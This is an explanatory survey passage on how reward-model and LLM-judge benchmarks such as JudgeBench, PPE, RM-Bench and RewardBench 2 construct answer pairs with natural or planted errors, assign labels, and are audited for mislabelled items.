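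A benchmark should therefore not rank a model against others on pairs that model generated. Using several generators spreads the disadvantage among them. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) combines both JudgeBench sets into 620 pairs for a similar reason. A reward model fine-tuned from the generator might also share its blind spots, but none of the reward models Tan and colleagues tested was built on GPT-4o.

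### Is judging an answer easier than finding it?

A judge only has to pick the correct answer from two candidates, so judging seems easier than solving the problem. Tan and colleagues compared the two tasks by having four models answer the questions behind the 350 pairs. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Overall: solving | Overall: judging | Mathematics: solving | Mathematics: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging |
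|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 | 56.9 | 63.3 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

On average, each model judged answers about as well as it solved problems, except Gemini, which judged better. Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated. But all four models were better at judging mathematics than at doing it, and better at writing programs than at judging them.

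Similar percentages on solving and judging don't indicate similar skill, because a random guess is right one time in ten on a ten-option question but far more often when choosing between two responses. GPT-4o's solving score also partly reflects how the questions were selected, since the benchmark contains only questions that GPT-4o sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong.

In a larger experiment, the link held overall but depended on difficulty. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models accept or reject individual solutions written by the same 15 models. Over all problems, better solvers were better checkers. The correlation exceeded 0.9 on problems of medium difficulty, but on hard ones extra solving ability barely helped, and checking accuracy in mathematics levelled off at around 65%. One reason is that the checkers tended to solve the problem themselves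 and compare results. When they wrongly rejected a solution to a hard problem, their own answer contained a mistake 39% of the time.

Some newer models are exceptions. In *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked lower as a judge than its general ability suggests. A designer therefore can't infer how well a model judges from how well it solves problems, particularly in programming.

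### The larger sample in Preference Proxy Evaluations

In PPE, Frick and colleagues applied the same idea on a larger scale to evaluate reward models. They used five benchmarks with automatic checks: MMLU-Pro for knowledge, MATH for mathematics, GPQA for graduate-level science, MBPP-Plus for programming and IFEval for following instructions. From each benchmark they took up to 500 prompts, and they sampled 32 responses per prompt from each of four models: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Every comparison is still between answers from the same model.

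PPE also filters more strictly than JudgeBench. With some exceptions, Frick and colleagues dropped a prompt if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of its responses were correct, which leaves prompts with 4 to 28 correct responses out of 32. The upper limit removes prompts that are too easy for the generator, and the lower limit is meant to remove lucky guesses with nonsensical reasoning. The final set has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, and five correct-incorrect pairs per prompt for measuring pairwise accuracy.

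The filter sharply reduces the yield from strong generators. At p = 0.95, 32 samples include at least one mistake 81% of the time, but the required four mistakes only about 7% of the time. The lower limit is less effective against guessing. A model that guesses among ten options still gets at least four of 32 right about 40% of the time, and with GPQA's four options this rises to about 97%. This may be one reason GPQA was so hard to judge. Every trained reward model and LLM judge in the published comparison had an accuracy between 53% and 63% on it.

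Reward models again scored much lower than on RewardBench. ArmoRM, which led the first RewardBench ranking with 97.3% on Reasoning, scored 71% on PPE's mathematics pairs and 54% on its programming pairs. The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, averaged 69% over the five benchmarks.

### Why natural errors might make a better test

Frick and colleagues object to artificial errors, so the incorrect responses in their benchmark, PPE, contain "unforced" errors, which the generator made while trying to answer correctly. The reward model compares these responses with others from the same generator, as it does in use. A reward model that has only learned to recognise the kind of mistake that designers plant has little advantage on PPE. Frick and colleagues sampled 32 responses per prompt to get more variety and a harder test, since a larger sample is more likely to include a response that exploits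 the reward model's flaws. They also note that picking the best of 32 responses moves the output about as far from the policy's usual behaviour as reinforcement learning does.

The argument is strongest when the generator resembles the policy that the reward model will score. Llama 3 8B's errors are a realistic test of a reward model that will train Llama 3 8B, but a much stronger policy makes different mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found that weak generators often contradict themselves or make other surface-level errors, while strong ones tend to carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent solution. One of their checkers, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the incorrect mathematics solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B.

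In PPE, all 13 trained reward models were worse at separating correct from incorrect responses when the responses came from GPT-4o mini than when they came from Gemma or Llama. An old set of responses sampled from one model may therefore become unrepresentative as well as easy, so a developer who wants natural errors needs to sample new ones from a current policy.

Natural errors also give the designer less control. Two samples may take different routes to an answer and differ in dozens of sentences, only one of which contains the mistake. If a reward model picks the incorrect response, the designer can't tell whether it missed the mistake or preferred something else about that response.

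In other cases the samples differ too little. Some models wrote almost identical programs for MBPP-Plus, so Frick and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for comments explaining each part of the code. This produced more variety but made the prompt somewhat less realistic, since ordinary users rarely ask for code this way.

### Tasks without a checker, and cues that remain

The method works only where a program can decide correctness, as with mathematics, multiple-choice questions, code with tests and explicit formatting instructions. Reward models also have to score advice, summaries and long factual answers, most of which a program cannot check. A high score on same-model pairs is therefore evidence about only a narrow part of a reward model's work. The check also usually covers only the final answer, so a response marked correct can contain false statements elsewhere.

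Length can still indicate which answer is correct. Frick and colleagues tested a rule that always prefers the longer response. It scored between 48% and 52% on four of PPE's benchmarks, as expected if length is uninformative, but only 31% on MBPP-Plus. Incorrect programs in that benchmark are usually longer, so always choosing the shorter response would score about 69%. Only one of the trained reward models they compared did better, with 74%. The request for explanatory comments may have contributed to the length difference, though Frick and colleagues did not test the original prompt for comparison.

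The problem could be much larger with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that incorrect responses tended to be longer for nearly every model it tested, and that responses cut off at the length limit could not fully explain this. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), incorrect responses to MATH problems averaged over 6,000 tokens and correct ones under 3,000. But that comparison mixes easy and hard questions, and models tend to write longer responses and make more mistakes on hard ones.

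Comparing responses to the same question removes this confusion, and the gap remains. *ShorterBetter* (2025) sampled ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems from two small reasoning models and kept only problems with both correct and incorrect responses, much as JudgeBench does. Incorrect responses were on average 5,541 tokens longer for one model and 5,910 for the other. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern across several reasoning models but almost no length gap for most ordinary chat models. The choice of GPT-4o may therefore explain JudgeBench's balanced lengths as much as the method does. These measurements include the chain of thought, so a benchmark that shows only the final answers may have a smaller gap.

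Expressions of uncertainty may also reveal which answer is correct. In the same experiments, two reasoning models used words such as "perhaps", "wait" and "alternatively" more often when they were wrong, even after adjusting for length. A simple classifier given only such words predicted correctness with F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.86 for the two models. (F1 combines the share of predicted positives that are right with the share of real positives found.) A classifier that calls every response correct would also reach 0.86 if 76% of the responses were correct, so these scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The difference in wording is still a concern, because many reward models penalise expressions of uncertainty and could pick the right answer for that reason alone.

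Adding more generators doesn't remove these cues, and can bring back the ones that same-model pairs avoid. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) draws responses from four models, at several levels of randomness and with both short and long reasoning. This covers more kinds of error than one generator can, but when a pair mixes two generators, style may again show which response is correct. PPE avoids this by using several generators but taking both responses in each pair from the same one. A designer who does the same still has to compare the length and wording of correct and incorrect responses separately for each generator and task, because an average over the whole set can hide a leak as large as the one in MBPP-Plus.

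## Putting subtle errors into good answers

When no program can check the answers to a prompt, a designer can create the fault on purpose. Liu and colleagues did this for the chat pairs in RM-Bench by having a model put a mistake into a good answer. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used two other methods in *RewardBench 2*. They asked models to answer with mistakes from the start, and they altered prompts slightly so that a good answer to the new prompt misses the point of the old one.

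### A planted error from prompt to pair

Liu and colleagues began with AlpacaEval prompts and removed 286 that don't concern facts about the world, such as "How are you feeling today?". GPT-4o answered the remaining 519 and then wrote a corrupted copy of each answer, noting which words contained the error. Human annotators checked that the first answer was correct and that the second contained an error. If either check failed, they dropped the prompt. The paper gives the number of surviving prompts as 183 in its description of the method and 129 in its dataset statistics, so either 35% or 25% of the 519 passed.

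One of the surviving prompts is "What happened to Schrödinger's cat?", and its corrupted answer contains the same physics error as the earlier example. GPT-4o then condensed both answers, since RM-Bench tests each pair in several styles. The condensed answers are 19 words long and identical except that one has "superposition" where the other has "entanglement". A reward model that consistently scores the correct answer higher must be responding to that difference.

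The longer versions of the same pair are less well controlled. In the longer plain-text version, the correct answer also gives Schrödinger's nationality and the year 1935, and explains that the experiment is only a metaphor. The wrong answer leaves out all three, so a reward model could prefer the correct answer for its extra detail. Across the chat pairs, though, the longer plain-text answers average more tokens when wrong (406) than when correct (351). The condensed answers average 40 in both cases. A designer who wants the error to be the only difference should compare the two texts word by word and restore anything else that changed.

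Annotators also need to check that each planted error is a single error and that the new statement is actually wrong. One of Liu and colleagues' examples moves the Chinese city of Changchun to the wrong province but also changes its winter sports to spring sports, which makes two errors. Another replaces salt with pepper in a recipe for tomatoes and eggs, which changes the recipe without making it false.

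### Refusals and the cues they leave

RM-Bench's 441 safety pairs contain no subtle errors. For 157 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the chosen response is a helpful answer from GPT-4o, and the rejected response is a needless refusal that GPT-4o wrote when instructed to be overcautious. For the other 284 prompts, which are harmful, the chosen response is a refusal from GPT-4o, and the rejected response is a harmful answer from an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B.

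In the 284 harmful-prompt pairs, either the writer's identity or the presence of a refusal is enough to predict the label perfectly. A rule that always prefers refusals would score 64% on the whole set. The needless refusals may also be identifiable by their wording, because GPT-4o was told to open them with a specific apology. If its ordinary refusals open differently, a rule that penalises that exact apology and otherwise prefers refusals could get nearly every pair right without using the prompt. Searching the responses for the apology would show whether this works.

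The reward model with the best overall average scored 95.7% on the safety pairs, compared with 54.5% to 69.5% in the other three domains. A refusal is easier to recognise than a wrong fact, so this gap doesn't prove a leak. But it does mean that safety pairs can raise a benchmark's average without testing sensitivity to small errors.

### Asking for wrong answers

For RewardBench 2's Factuality set, Malik and colleagues collected ordinary answers from a pool of nine models. They also collected answers written with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's message) that told the model to make subtle factual errors. Two LLM judges labeled the answers accurate or inaccurate, and each item sets one accurate answer against three inaccurate ones. An ordinary answer can therefore be used as a rejected answer if the model made a mistake without being told to.

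Some of the errors are not very subtle. One prompt is about how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket. One rejected answer includes a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes, and another includes a 90-minute limit on each innings. A reader who knows little about cricket might believe the time limit, but the bonus sounds made up.

Malik and colleagues tried building the set with only natural errors, only requested errors, or both. The natural errors were hardest for reward models, which suggests that the models are good at detecting requested ones. Using only natural errors would have left too few items, so the final mix has 213 natural and 269 requested cases (the released set is slightly smaller, at 475 items). The researchers also compared taking all four answers from one model with mixing models. Mixing made no clear difference to difficulty, and scores under the different arrangements correlated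 above 0.85, so they mixed models.

### Changing the prompt instead of the answer

The Focus set adapts the method that Zeng and colleagues used for LLMBar. A language model rewrites user prompts to ask for something slightly different, and the answers to the rewritten prompts become the rejected responses. One user asked for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The chosen response gives both. The three rejected responses discuss the bomb's effect on postwar diplomacy, its environmental damage, and the shift in American public opinion. All three could be accurate and well written, but none answers the question.

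The label for this kind of pair depends on relevance, so nobody has to check facts. Focus also avoids the unequal writers of LLMBar's Neighbor pairs, because both kinds of response come from the same pool of eight models. However, Malik and colleagues verified the method by hand without checking each of the 495 items, so a "wrong" answer could be acceptable if the rewritten prompt stayed too close to the original.

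The top model in the first results scored 98.4% on Focus and 84.6% on Factuality, where random guessing would give 25%. Both scores depend heavily on training data. When Malik and colleagues trained the same base model on two preference collections, it scored 71.3% on Focus and 74.3% on Factuality with Tulu data, and 93.7% and 62.9% with Skywork data. Detecting that an answer is off topic is evidently a different skill from detecting that it is false, so a model's score on one can't be used to judge its ability on the other.

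### Why a planted error may be easier to find

Frick and colleagues, who prefer natural errors, argue that forcing errors biases how they look and occur. Planting an error can also leave a feature that reveals the tampering rather than the falsehood. The bat-smacking bonus is an extreme case. In a milder case, the model planting the error might change a fact in one place but not another, so that one sentence contradicts the rest of the answer. A reward model trained on many planted errors could learn to spot such features and score well without knowing the facts.

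Planted errors may also be easier to catch for a reason unrelated to style. To plant an error deliberately, a model must have learned the correct fact, so planted errors tend to involve facts that other models have probably learned too. When a model makes an unintended error, it often hasn't learned the relevant fact, and a reward model built on a similar language model may not have learned it either. A high score on planted errors would then reflect real knowledge but overstate how many of a policy's own mistakes the reward model can catch. The RewardBench 2 comparison is consistent with both explanations.

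Other comparisons point in different directions, partly because they vary more than the origin of the error:

- *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared how judges grade real student solutions and synthetic ones. The judges did worse on the students' work and misjudged more than a quarter of it severely. The synthetic errors were more predictable and less varied. The study covers only 14 problems and 224 solutions, and students may err in ways that language models don't.
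- Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges on clinical notes. They measured how often a judge scored a flawed note below its correct twin, with half credit for ties. One judge reached 0.939 on statements that the researchers had added or altered, but 0.827 on a separate collection of errors labelled by physicians. However, that collection has no consultation transcripts to check the text against, which could explain the drop by itself.
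- *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) found the opposite pattern with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The model detected 64% and 58% of planted flaws on two sets of mathematics problems, compared with 76% and 74% of the errors in the standard versions.

The third result probably depends on where the flaws were. In the same study, the process reward model's accuracy was 67.8% on flawed solutions that still reached the right answer, while it detected 93.8% of those that ended in a wrong answer. It also recognised circular reasoning 91% of the time but omitted steps only 49% of the time. Planted errors therefore vary in difficulty, and a designer can make them harder to detect by choosing their type and position.

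### Do results on planted errors carry over?

The ranking matters more than the absolute score when choosing a reward model. If every model scores ten points lower on natural errors than on planted ones, a benchmark of planted errors still ranks the best model first. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) tested something close to this by validating automatic text-quality metrics on answers that a language model had deliberately degraded. On question answering, the results correlated above 0.9 with validation against human judgements. The agreement was weaker for summaries and translations, so a designer can't assume that it holds for every task.

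*HalluPeer* (2026) tested directly whether detectors rely on the fingerprints of the model that planted the errors. It trained detectors to find false statements in scientific peer reviews, using errors planted by Qwen3-32B. When Mistral and Llama models planted the test errors instead, the average F1 score on the main detection task changed by only 0.01 to 0.02. The detectors had evidently learned more than Qwen's habits, although different models could share a fingerprint. In 1,161 real reviews, the best detector found all 20 genuine errors but had a false-positive rate of 22.1%, or roughly 250 false alarms. Its perfect detection rate is therefore weak evidence that it can separate true statements from false ones.

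Results from planted errors may not carry over to natural ones, even when the two closely resemble each other. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) collected 100 multiplication mistakes that a model had made by itself and drew 10,000 planted alternatives at each point of failure. The planted errors included nearly all the natural ones, but training on planted errors still failed to teach models to correct their own mistakes. That study was about training rather than testing, but *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) likewise warns that good results on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones in benchmarks for detecting false statements.

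Belikova and Rykov also describe a compromise they call semi-natural errors. The designer makes mistakes more likely without dictating them, for instance by withholding a document the model needs to answer a question. The model then makes its own mistakes, but the test set contains too many caused by missing information.

### What planting makes possible

Natural errors are hard to collect for open-ended tasks. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) points out that they are infrequent, unpredictable, different between models, and expensive to annotate, whereas the exact location of a planted error is already known. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a rule-based checker examined 587 unmodified runs of clinical AI agents that had passed the benchmark's own grading, and flagged nine. At that rate, collecting 100 natural examples would take about 6,500 accepted runs.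 All nine also had the same fault, a missing laboratory check, so they would make a narrow test.

Experts then have to find and label any errors. For *OptArgus* (2026), thirteen models each translated 484 problems into mathematical optimisation models, giving 6,292 outputs to assess. *OptArgus* warns that expert labelling would cost considerably more for harder problems.

Planting errors also allows tests that an answer checker can't provide. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* uses easy visual questions that several models answer correctly. A model inserts one error into the reasoning, such as a misread image or an invalid deduction, but keeps the final answer right. A checker that compares only final answers would mark both the original and the altered response correct, so sampling responses and labeling them with that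 checker would never produce such a pair.

Planting different types of error can also reveal which ones a judge tends to miss. Fox and colleagues made some notes wrong by adding or changing a statement and others by removing a fact. The judge that scored 0.939 on additions and changes scored only 0.634 on omissions, where 0.5 is chance. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar gap. Its judges found most planted false findings but undercounted missing ones when a report lacked more than one. GPT-4.1, which had planted these errors, showed no special advantage in finding them. A benchmark whose planted errors are all false statements, like RM-Bench's chat set, would not reveal this weakness.

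### Making sure the fault is really there

Attempts to plant an error can fail. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, and 44% of the attempts failed verification, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) argues that such failures limit every measurement built on the data. If the intended error is missing, a judge that correctly finds no difference is marked wrong.

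*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) applies three useful checks to errors planted in medical answers. An LLM judge decides whether the error is of the intended type, whether it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and whether it fits grammatically into the text. Clinicians also review the results. Outside medicine, the second check could be whether the error affects what the user wanted to know, which would have caught the pepper in the recipe.

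Where a verifier exists, it can confirm that the altered answer is wrong. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) contains 250 pairs of formal mathematical proofs, one correct and one faulty, with five kinds of error that range from a single changed symbol to long, impressive-looking nonsense. For four of the five kinds, Lean, a program that checks proofs, accepted every correct proof and rejected every faulty one. The fifth kind replaces the proof with Python code, which Lean can't read. The labels are reliable, but the writer's identity is again a possible cue, because DeepSeek-Prover wrote the correct proofs and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote or edited the faulty ones. Claude Opus 4.5 also had the highest score as a judge, 70.1% when it rated each proof separately, and it's unclear whether it benefited from judging errors it had produced itself.

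When answers are based on a document, a designer can avoid leaving signs of editing in the answer by changing the document instead. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) keeps a human-written answer and changes a fact in the source passages, rewriting every passage that states or implies it. The answer is right with the original passages and wrong with the altered ones. This suits judges that assess one answer at a time, but a reward model's scores for different prompts aren't comparable. To test a reward model, a designer could write a second answer that fits the altered passages and present both answers with each version of the source. Each answer would be correct with one version and wrong with the other, so a model that preferred the same answer both times would score exactly 50%.

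## Deciding which answer is correct

Sampling answers and planting errors both produce candidate pairs, but each pair needs a label before it can serve as a test item. A designer has to decide what "better" means before choosing who or what will check the answers.

### What "better" means

In JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues rank following the instruction first, correctness second and style last, so a correct proof beats a wrong one even if the wrong one is better written.

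The order is harder to apply when a response follows the instruction only partly. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) describes a RewardBench 2 item that asks whether brain MRI scans ever involve dyes. The chosen response stays on brain scans but contains medical errors, while one rejected response is accurate but drifts to scans of the liver and lymph nodes. The label is right if drifting breaks the instruction, but otherwise the accurate response should have been chosen. Land and Bikel consider either choice defensible, which makes the item a poor test.

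In RewardBench 2's Precise IF set, each prompt carries an extra constraint, such as answering without the letter "u". Malik and colleagues could not say in advance whether a poor answer that meets the constraint is better than a good one that misses it. They therefore took all four responses to a prompt from one model, which keeps general quality similar, and dropped constraints that tend to ruin the answer, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

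### Votes from users

Frick and colleagues argue for using users' preferences as the standard instead. Votes from thousands of people average out the individual tastes that affect labels from an LLM judge or a few experts. One part of PPE therefore uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and pick a winner. Frick and colleagues sampled 50,000 of these contests, removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, and kept 16,038. The votes come from 6,120 people and cover 20 models and more than 121 languages, although 8,842 of the prompts are in English. New votes can replace the set when its models become outdated or its items leak into training data.

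Tan and colleagues object that voters are unreliable on hard problems. Most people can tell whether an answer follows an instruction and whether they like its style, but checking a long proof or program takes expertise and time. Voters may then pick the answer that is longer or sounds more plausible. The objection matters for PPE because 2,564 of its voting prompts involve mathematics.

User votes and program-checked labels support different conclusions. One vote is weak evidence about a pair of responses, but each of the 20 models appears in about 1,600 pairs on average, enough to compare a reward model's ranking of the models with the voters' ranking. A high score on the votes shows that the reward model agrees with users' preferences, but not that it can detect errors. To test error detection, Frick and colleagues built the separate set of responses checked by programs, assuming that experts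 would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one.

For some pairs, only a preference label makes sense. *JudgeProfile* gives the example of two home workout plans. All 19 LLM judges found one plan more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent verdicts on insight found the other more insightful. The judges split 8 to 11 on which was better overall. Neither choice is an error, so a correctness benchmark should exclude the pair.

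### Programs that check answers

A program that checks answers applies the same rule to every response, but the rule can be incomplete. Unit tests run code on selected inputs, so they miss any bug that those inputs don't trigger. In one RM-Bench task, the code must return the numbers of even and odd palindromes up to a limit. The chosen solution returns "(evenCount, oddCount)", which in JavaScript gives only the second number. The rejected solution correctly returns both. Tests can also fail good code. In one JudgeBench pair, the rejected solution uses an efficient method but imports a library that the test environment lacked. The chosen solution runs there but would be too slow for the contest site that set the problem.

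Answer matching has a similar problem with formatting. JudgeBench's multiple-choice prompts told the model to repeat the letter of its answer five times, and a program searched for the repeated capital letter. One response to the question about the jaw muscle chose the correct option, I, but ended with "IIIIi", so the program marked it wrong. If Tan and colleagues had paired it with another correct response, both would have named the right muscle, and a judge could have matched the label just by noticing the typo.

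They therefore added a second check. They gave GPT-4o-mini the question, the response and the correct option, and used it to determine whether the response had selected that option. They discarded any response on which the two checks disagreed. The checks agreed on 97.7% of 7,000 responses from GPT-4o and 99.5% of 7,000 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leaving about 160 and 35 disagreements respectively.

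These numbers are small, but if even one correct response is wrongly marked incorrect, a question the model always answers correctly can appear to provide a usable pair. Only 347 questions had both correct and incorrect responses from GPT-4o. At worst, 160 formatting errors, each on a different question outside that set, could have added 160 false candidates, almost half as many as the 347.

A second check can't catch an error in the answer key, because both checks use the same key. One JudgeBench question asks how far a hawk's falling prey travels along its curved path. The correct distance is 209.1 metres, but the key in MMLU-Pro gives 198.7. Both responses in the pair are wrong, and one is the chosen response only because it matches the key. According to Land and Bikel, the error arose when MMLU-Pro's developers turned an existing problem into a ten-option question.

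The labels in Precise IF came from constraint checkers, which test whether a response literally follows a rule. One item asks for at least ten palindromes of five or more letters. Land and Bikel count seven valid ones in the chosen response and eight in a rejected one, so neither meets the constraint. The chosen response includes "Rottor", which reads the same backwards but isn't a word. A program that only reverses letters would accept it. Malik and colleagues checked every item by hand to make sure that meeting the constraint had not spoiled the answer, but a person can easily miss a miscount.

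### Majority votes and agreement between models

Questions from real users rarely come with an answer key. For RewardBench 2's Math set, Malik and colleagues sampled five answers from each of eight models and took the most common one as correct. A small language model then compared each response with that answer, because exact matching fails when answers differ in rounding, units or wording. The small model also made mistakes, so the researchers checked all 183 items by hand.

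Majority voting works only when models make different mistakes. The hand check is supposed to catch shared mistakes, but it missed some wrong labels. In one item, the chosen solution to an equation mixes up the constants c and C, while a rejected solution keeps them separate and gets the right answer.

For the Factuality set, GPT-4o labelled each response. Malik and colleagues then assembled the responses into groups of four, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate response in each group. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of groups on which the two models disagreed.

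How much this helps depends on whether the models err independently. Suppose two models each misjudge 10% of simple right-or-wrong cases. If their errors are independent, both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%, so about 1.2% of the labels they agree on are wrong. If the models share half their errors, both are right in 85% of cases and both are wrong in 5%, so about 5.6% of the labels they agree on are wrong.

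Discarding disagreements also removes difficult cases. *JudgeProfile* examined pairs where two LLM judges preferred different responses. The judges agreed on which response was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. A factuality set that keeps only pairs with unanimous verdicts will therefore tend to lose the claims that are hardest to check.

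Labels from a model can also favour related models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) notes that some of the Chat Hard labels in the original RewardBench came from GPT-4, which gives an advantage to reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests the judging of long research reports, takes its labels from scores by Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini. The paper acknowledges the risk of circularity but notes that only one of its 19 tested models, GPT-4.1, had any part in the labelling. This rules out most direct overlap, but the labels may still reflect preferences that many language models share. The benchmark also keeps only reports whose scores lie within 10 points of each other on a 100-point scale, so a small scoring error can reverse a label.

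### Human annotators

Expert judgment is the remaining option for long responses that have no answer key. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, expert annotators judged whether each response was correct, and the majority verdict became the label. After several pilot rounds, the instructions were to focus on major errors and omissions. This makes agreement easier, but it has annotators overlook the small errors that a subtle benchmark needs.

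Majority voting is also a poor way to decide whether an answer contains a subtle error. If each of three annotators has a 40% chance of spotting an error, at least two will spot it 35% of the time, but at least one will 78% of the time, so a vote would often overrule the only person who noticed. *DeepResearch RewardBench* handles disagreement better by having three PhD-level annotators rank the reports independently and then discuss any differences until they agree. This lets one annotator point out an error to the other two.

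### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a share e of the pairs have reversed labels, and a reward model truly prefers the better response in a share a of pairs. It earns a point when it is right and the label is right, or when both are wrong. If its mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, its expected score is

$$s = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

| True accuracy | Score at 2% label errors | Score at 5% | Score at 10% |
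|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| 95% | 93.2% | 90.5% | 86.0% |
| 90% | 88.4% | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| 70% | 69.2% | 68.0% | 66.0% |

With 5% label errors, a perfect model scores 95%, and models with true accuracies of 95% and 90% score 90.5% and 86%. The gap between the last two shrinks only from 5 points to 4.5, so a few wrong labels have little effect on a ranking of mediocre models.

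Label errors matter more when the model being tested is highly accurate. A model that is actually right on 70% of pairs is marked wrong on 32% of them, and label errors cause about a ninth of those losses. A model that is right on 98% is marked wrong on 6.8%, and label errors cause 72% of the losses, so a developer who studies that model's apparent mistakes will mostly be looking at mistakes in the benchmark. A score clearly above 1 − e is also a warning sign, because a model can only reach it by agreeing with wrong labels.

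Subtle pairs have more label errors because the intended difference between the responses is small. A checker can miss it, and any accidental difference can outweigh it.

Selecting hard items also selects wrong labels. If 20 of 1,000 pairs have wrong labels, and we keep only the pairs where a model with 95% accuracy disagrees with the label, we will keep about 19 of the 20 wrong labels and 49 of the 980 correct ones. About 28% of the labels in this "hard" set of 68 pairs will be wrong, compared with 2% before. Labels therefore need rechecking after any filter that keeps the items strong models get wrong.

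### Audits of existing benchmarks

Land and Bikel audited all four of the main benchmarks that use correctness labels without a vote, namely RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, along with three sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected verdicts from 114 models, six of them reward models, on 20,986 items. Their method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. It describes the probability that a model of ability θ agrees with an item's label as

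$$P = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(k(\theta-b)\big)$$

where b is the item's difficulty, k controls how steeply the curve changes, and c and d are its values for very weak and very strong models. On a sound item, stronger models agree with the label more often. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flagged it if the second curve fitted better, meaning that agreement with the label falls as ability rises.

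Land and Bikel flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4, which read arguments for both sides, rated 81% of these as mislabeled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding matters of taste, it rated 95% as mislabeled. GPT-5.4 may share biases with the other strong models, so these figures are not fully independent, but Land and Bikel also read the most strongly flagged items themselves.

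Adding up their counts gives flagged shares of 4.0% for RewardBench, 6.5% for RM-Bench, 8.7% for JudgeBench and 10.1% for RewardBench 2. These shares exclude items on which all the generative models gave the same answer. Most of those items have correct labels, so the flagged shares would be somewhat lower if all items were included.

| Benchmark and subset | Basis of the label | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
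| RewardBench Chat | model win rates or LLM grades, hand check | 13% |
| RewardBench Chat Hard | LLM grades or fit to the instruction, hand check | 10% |
| RewardBench Reasoning | unit tests, reference solutions | under 1% |
| RewardBench 2 Factuality | agreement of two LLMs | 10% |
| RewardBench 2 Precise IF | constraint checker, hand check | 21% |
| RewardBench 2 Math | majority vote, hand check | 9% |
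| RewardBench 2 Focus | altered prompt | 10% |
| RM-Bench Chat, equal styles | planted error, hand check | 13% |
| RM-Bench Chat, plain against elaborate | planted error, hand check | 32% |
| RM-Bench Code | unit tests | 10–12% |
| RM-Bench Math | answer matching | 1–3% |
| JudgeBench Knowledge | answer key, second check by an LLM | 14% |
| JudgeBench Coding | unit tests, second check by an LLM | 3% |

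No method is reliable everywhere. Unit tests gave few suspicious labels in RewardBench and many in RM-Bench. The 21% share of suspicious labels for Precise IF may be too high, because strong models can prefer a fluent response that misses a constraint, which makes a correct label look wrong. A low share of suspicious labels also doesn't make a pair a good test of correctness. RewardBench's mathematics labels are mostly right, but a reward model can still identify the correct response from the boxed-answer formatting.

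The 32% for RM-Bench comes from pairs in which the chosen response is short and plain and the rejected one is long and formatted. The underlying pairs are the same as in the row above, so the extra 19 points come mainly from the change in style. Elaborate formatting may mislead even strong models, which is what the benchmark tests, but some of the short responses no longer do what the user asked. A request for a whitepaper gets one sentence describing the project, and a request for a program gets one sentence restating the task. Such a response fails the first step in Tan and colleagues' order of priorities, however accurate it is.

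The fit excluded a further 27 items because every generative model rejected their labels. Land and Bikel read these items and judged 22 of the labels wrong and five a matter of taste. Fifteen of the 27 came from the same chat pairs of plain and elaborate answers.

An earlier check of RewardBench was more favourable. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) had three doctoral students in language processing relabel 50 of the items that its ten best models most often got wrong. Their labels agreed with the original ones 98% of the time. Such items should contain more wrong labels than average, so the result is encouraging, but one disagreement in 50 is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%.

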